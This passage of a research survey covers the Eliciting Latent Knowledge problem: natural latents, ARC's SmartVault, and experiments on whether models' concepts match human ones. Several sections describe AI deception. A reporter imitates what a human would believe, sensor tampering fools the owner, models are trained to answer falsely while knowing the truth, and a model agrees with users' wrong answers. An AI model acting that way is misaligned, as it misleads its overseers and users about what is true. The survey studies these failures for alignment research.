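| The temperature and the position of one molecule in chunk 1 | Yes | No, chunk 2 doesn't reveal the position |
| The complete state of chunk 1 | Yes | No |

The theorem follows from the fact that a mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so anything calculated from X₁ is then independent of anything calculated from X₂. If Λ′ is redundant, it can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

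Bob's latent variable is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's is natural, it is also redundant, so it must be a function of Bob's. If Bob's is natural too, each determines the other.

Alice's guarantee has to hold for every possible Bob, so Λᴬ must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ is trivially independent of X₂ once X₁ is fixed, and Λᴬ would then have to be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂. A real AI is unlikely to use the complete state of one chunk of gas to explain another, so a concept that isn't redundant may still translate, but without a guarantee.

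### Two thousand coin flips

Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measured the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one of the observables. The mediation error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the observables are independent given the mediator. Given the mediator, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

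In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is approximately redundant because the second batch nearly always has the same median.

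The exceptions occur when the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty is roughly one bit inside that band and almost zero outside it, so it averages about 0.06 bits (the exact figure is 0.058). The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about Carol's median, given the bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is about three times the actual value.

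### What the theorem offers the SmartVault's owner

Suppose Alice owns ARC's SmartVault, Bob is the predictor, and Alice's latent variable is whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The observables are the camera picture and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Suppose also, for illustration, that the diamond is there half the time and each sensor is independently right 99.9% of the time. Each reading then leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's latent variables determine Alice's to within 0.023 bits. If the sensors are right only 95% of the time, each leaves 0.286 bits and the bound rises to 0.57 bits, more than half of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

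When the bound is tight, it supports the claim that a direct translator exists, which ARC could only hope was true. The predictor may have no variable for diamonds, but if its variables together explain why the camera and the scale agree, they contain the answer to the owner's question. The theorem doesn't show how to find the translator, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the "hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that training on human labels will find the translator, since a human simulator fits the same labels.

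Tampering also undermines the guarantee. A faked camera image no longer shows whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails in the cases ELK is about. The error measure can hide this because it is an average. If tampering happens on one night in 10,000, complete uncertainty about the diamond on those nights adds only 0.0001 bits. The error bound could therefore be very small even if the translation failed on every night with tampering.

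Choosing observables other than sensor readings might help. In the gas example, the observables are the states of the gas itself. For the vault, they could be the two halves of the diamond. Either half is roughly enough to tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and putting an image in front of the camera changes neither half. The theorem also allows Alice and Bob to disagree about other observables, so they needn't make the same predictions about the camera.

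The AI and the owner do have to agree about the two halves, however, and they may not if the AI understands thefts better. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (March 2026) argues more generally, in a footnote, that theorems about natural latents don't apply to a superintelligent AI, whose predictive model will be stronger than ours. That is too sweeping, because the agents need to agree only about the chosen observables. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix also suggests that a small disagreement would add only a small error. But the objection holds when the AI has a better model of what the owner is asking about.

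Wentworth's approach also suggests a different way to use labels. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which Wentworth and Lorell take as a sign that babies have already identified most of the candidate meanings. Similarly, one could first search an AI's model for natural latents over the vault's contents and then use a few labels to choose among them. "What a person would conclude from the video" would not be a candidate if a fake image could make it differ from the state of the diamond's two halves. If tampering were rare, though, it would come close enough to pass an approximate test. Unlike ARC's worst-case approach, this search relies on the world having a structure that any good predictor will use.

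The theorem matches concepts by their role in prediction, but people may value something for other reasons. Suppose floor creaks and cold drafts always occur together, and a person blames a ghost for both while an AI attributes them to an open window. If the person and the AI agree on how often creaks and drafts occur, "a ghost is here" translates as "the window is open". This translation is right for predicting drafts, but it is no use to a person who wants the ghost to be happy.

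### Objections from 2023 that still apply

In 2023, critics of Wentworth's program wrote out full proofs of two of his earlier results and listed what the theory lacked. One objection was that his theorems described infinite limits, while useful concepts operate at finite distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it applies to two finite observables and gives explicit error bounds.

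It does not answer the objection that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, they share redundant information, because either position reveals the side. But physicists often describe such a pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and the distance doesn't reveal the side. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favors some divisions over others. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division.

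The critics also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard a calculation is. A scrambled message can contain everything in the original and still be impossible to unscramble in practice. Similarly, even if Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, that function may be too long to write down or too slow to run. ARC's complexity penalty had this problem when the direct translator grew longer than the human simulator, and the theorem doesn't limit the translator's length.

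The second part of the natural abstraction hypothesis also remains unproved. The theorem shows when translation is possible, but not that different minds will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it when predicting one from the other. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. They cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations, but don't derive this similarity from the theorem.

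### A proof that failed and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker definition, the stochastic natural latent. Under that definition, either observable reveals everything that the pair reveals about the latent variable, but the variable's exact value may stay uncertain. Under the definition given above, that of a deterministic natural latent, either observable fixes the value. In the comments under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a reader gave the example of a cold room that fogs a mirror and causes goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, someone who sees the mirror learns nearly everything about the temperature that they could learn from their skin, but still doesn't know the exact figure. The matching deterministic variable is roughly whether the temperature is in the range that fogs mirrors.

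Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones give a stronger guarantee of translation. The post announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof to improve its bound and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026). The flaw did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses deterministic latents throughout. But the online version of *Natural Latents* explains that the failed result was meant to show that using only deterministic latents loses no generality.

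In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof of the claim, which he had developed with language models over about a month and checked in the proof assistant Lean. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic latent. The multiple was 1,771 in Lorell's proof, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. The smallest possible multiple is at least 1.948.

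With a multiple of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits. This is a weak guarantee, since a yes-or-no variable has at most one bit of uncertainty. If the true multiple is near 2, the error would be at most about 0.02 bits.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) offers another account of when two agents' latent variables correspond. Abram Demski, who introduced it to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), compares its goals and methods to Wentworth's. Condensation divides a description into parts so that a reader can answer a typical question from a few of them. Ordinary compression instead makes the description as short as possible, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question.

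A good division of data about two chunks of gas would store their temperature once, in a part used to answer questions about either chunk, and store the remaining details of each chunk separately. Storing the temperature twice would waste space, and mixing everything together would force a reader to go through the data on both chunks to learn about one. Eisenstat proved that if two agents divide the same data efficiently enough, the parts in their two divisions will approximately correspond.

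Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any mediator, so their guarantee covers only redundant concepts. Eisenstat's result puts a condition on Bob too, so it applies to an AI only if the AI's model is well organized in this sense. The result also starts from a given set of variables, so the objection about how to divide up the world applies to it too.

### Friendship, chairs and honesty

Both theories are easiest to apply to things like gases. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes work on natural latents for focusing on gases, dogs, coins and trees and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI concerns such values. It proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the mathematics, which ranges from balls in general, one particular ball and dogs to monogamy and consciousness.

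One reader doubted that even "chair" would pass, since rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a similar doubt about goodness, arguing that people who believe they have found a simple, natural concept of the good have usually left out much of what others value.

Another reader of the test list suggested adding honesty and asked whether someone who sets out poisoned ant bait is being dishonest. Most people would say no, because they don't see themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that honesty may make sense only between agents of a similar level that deal with one another. If so, a superintelligent AI could share our concept of honesty exactly and still not think it applied to us.

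## Experiments on whether models' concepts match human ones, 2023 to 2026

Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarity between separately trained neural networks as evidence that different minds arrive at the same concepts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns only from images and another only from text.

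A network represents each input as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar inputs nearby embeddings. The numbers in two networks have no common scale, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the average shared fraction reached only 0.16, or fewer than two items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement blurred by noise.

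### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A photograph of a car may have no close match in a set of 1,024 pictures, so two models can agree on its nearest neighbors only because there are no better candidates. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

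The larger set makes the test harder, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on it. Agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten items. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Lengthening the captions narrowed the gap between them only up to about 100 to 250 words.

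Other researchers dispute which kind of similarity grows with a model's ability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that large networks can score higher by chance because they have more dimensions and more pairs of layers to compare. They corrected for this by measuring how high the scores go when the captions are shuffled. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall geometry but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbors, so they concluded that only local neighborhoods converge. But they too used 1,024 pairs, where ten neighbors are about 1% of the set, and Koepke and colleagues interpret their result as the same coarse agreement.

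In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that the correction can remove the trend in overall geometry, and that global convergence "remains open". They also attributed at least part of the collapse in neighbor overlap to the finer scale of the comparison, and Koepke and colleagues would agree with them on that. The finer scale matters more for ontology identification, because the SmartVault's owner needs to tell a real diamond from a good fake, and the two would count as near neighbors in almost any set of pictures.

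### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used the similarity between models to translate text embeddings from one model's format to another's, without using any pairs of embeddings of the same text. Like de Blanc, they built maps in both directions and relied on structure alone. Their training method penalizes a pair of maps if translating an embedding to the other format and back changes it, if translation distorts the distances between texts, or if another network can tell translated embeddings from real ones.

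Each translator trained on a million short passages per model, taken from questions and Wikipedia answers, and the two models' sets shared no passages. In the test, a translated embedding counted as correct if it was closer to the right embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Across the 20 possible translations among five text models, the translators succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. For six of these translations, the two models' embeddings were so similar that they matched at least 99% of the time without being translated. For the other 14, untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

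| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text like the training text, between text models | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets, between text models | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records, between text models | 1% to 100%, and below half in 12 of 20 translations |
| Text like the training text, to or from CLIP, a model that also learned from images | 0% to 72% |

The experiment shows that people can sometimes find a translation between two models' concepts without labels. De Blanc had shown this only for a corridor of five squares. However, all of these models learned from human text, and the translators did worst on material unlike their training data, which is where ELK needs a translation to hold. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

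### No single dictionary of concepts

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to identify the concepts that make up an embedding, which a translation between whole embeddings doesn't do. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction in the model's activity, and people interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. If a model had one correct dictionary, its owner could search the dictionary for "diamond".

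In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique, complete dictionary of items that can't be divided further. They used eight autoencoders for the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

To test whether the smaller dictionaries were complete, researchers moved items into them from larger ones. Some of these items made the smaller dictionary better at reconstructing the model's activity, which means it had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it.

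To test whether items could be divided, researchers trained another autoencoder on a dictionary of 49,152 items. It split the item for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only about 55% of the variation among the items.

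The training method encourages such bundles because it penalizes the use of many items at once. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six items, one for each color and shape, and describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have an item for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with just one. The chosen dictionary size therefore partly determines which concepts appear in it.

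This is a flaw in the tool, and the model may still have a natural set of concepts that another method could find. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether such a set exists, and they studied only two fairly small models. But the result complicates any search for "diamond" in an AI's model. A dictionary may lack the concept even though the AI uses it, and an item that looks right may include something irrelevant, as the item for Einstein includes a capital E.

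### Chess concepts that people lacked

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so it is a better place than a language model to look for concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

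Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the lines of play it preferred with its activity along weaker alternatives, and looked for directions in that activity that separated the two. They kept a direction only if another network could learn it from example positions and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts these directions represented, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

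So an AI can have useful concepts that experts lack, and experts can learn from at least some of them. The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans are unable to learn, because it filtered out those that the other network failed to learn. Better play also doesn't prove that the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's concept. They may have learned a different rule that recommends the same moves, just as a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers in training. Chess is also an unusually favorable case. The player and the program already share the board, the pieces and the definition of winning, so the part of the ontology that defines the goal never changes.

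### Truth and what an evaluator would accept

To test whether a readout tracks the truth or what some person would say, researchers need a model whose output differs from what it has learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained language models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, could still recover the correct answers, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026).

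This shows that a model can give a false answer and still retain knowledge of the right one, but not that a probe tracks the truth in ARC's sense. The researchers knew the right answers, as any well-informed person would, so a probe that tracked "what a well-informed person would say" would have passed too.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to separate the two in a model's answers instead of its internal activity. During training they told the model how easily its evaluator could be fooled, and afterwards they asked it to answer for an evaluator who couldn't be fooled. In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it. A label in the prompt indicated the value of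 s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The final test used a label of 0%, which had never appeared in training.

The model's rate of false agreement was 47.9% without labels, 47.6% with randomly shuffled labels, and 21.6% on average with correct labels. Results varied widely across the nine training runs with correct labels, because three of them never overcame the model's habit of agreeing with the user.

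The test is easier than it looks. Whenever s was below 1, the model already got more reward for rejecting a wrong answer, so the 0% label extended a pattern that training had rewarded. For addition problems, an evaluator who can't be fooled judges every answer correctly. In the SmartVault, a model might instead take the same label to mean a very careful person watching the video. That person would still believe a perfect fake image, so the method would have produced a better human simulator.

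### Naming a concept in the model's own activity

A reporter would be unnecessary if a model could describe its own internal activity accurately. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of this ability in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They measured how the model's activity changes when a prompt asks it to talk about a concept, such as cats. They then added this change to its middle layers while it processed one exchange, and stopped before asking whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could therefore detect the injection only through what it had stored from that exchange.

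With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The injection barely changed the probability of "yes" on simple factual questions, so it did not just make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. But on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under some prompts, it shifted more on these questions than on the question about injection.

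The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Identifying every concept correctly would yield log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits of information. The best prompt yielded 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely options to about three. Under that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

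The 1.66 bits came from the best of 24 prompts. With the prompt that correctly described the injection, the explanatory document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The researchers also measured the 1.66 bits at layer 62, because the signal weakened before it reached the model's output. The document's effect varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

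The experiment is evidence of a limited link between a model's activity and its reports about that activity. But the researchers started with a human word, found the matching activity, and offered the same word as an option. They therefore didn't test ELK's hard cases, in which nobody has a word for the activity.

### Familiar concepts and unfamiliar ones

A language model has to learn human concepts to predict human text, whether or not the structure of the world favors those concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that models will share human concepts, but a simpler explanation is that language models copied them from the text, so finding them there is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues acknowledged the related problem that developers often aim for systems that reason like people. Shared architecture can also raise measured similarity. In *Convergence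 Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so a high score doesn't require learned concepts.

Agreement on familiar concepts is even weaker evidence about a model with knowledge its evaluators lack, because researchers can score a probe or a translator only where they have the answers. For something like ARC's unknown fact about transistors, a model couldn't learn a human concept from text, because people haven't written about it, and nobody could label examples to train a probe.

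These experiments arguably found more agreement between AI and human concepts than ARC assumes in its worst case, where the AI's model has no variable for diamonds. Simple probes can read correct answers inside real language models, and Jha and colleagues translated between some models' representations using only their structure. Grandmasters could use some concepts from AlphaZero, which learned without human games. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects this line of work to Collin Burns's argument for an "average-case approach to ELK", meant to work on the models that training actually produces.

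The reply is fair as a claim about the models tested so far. It can't meet ARC's worst-case standard, but it is relevant to how likely the worst case is. A stronger test would use a predictor trained mostly on sensor data, with little human description to copy, and would hide some facts from the evaluators until the reporter had answered.
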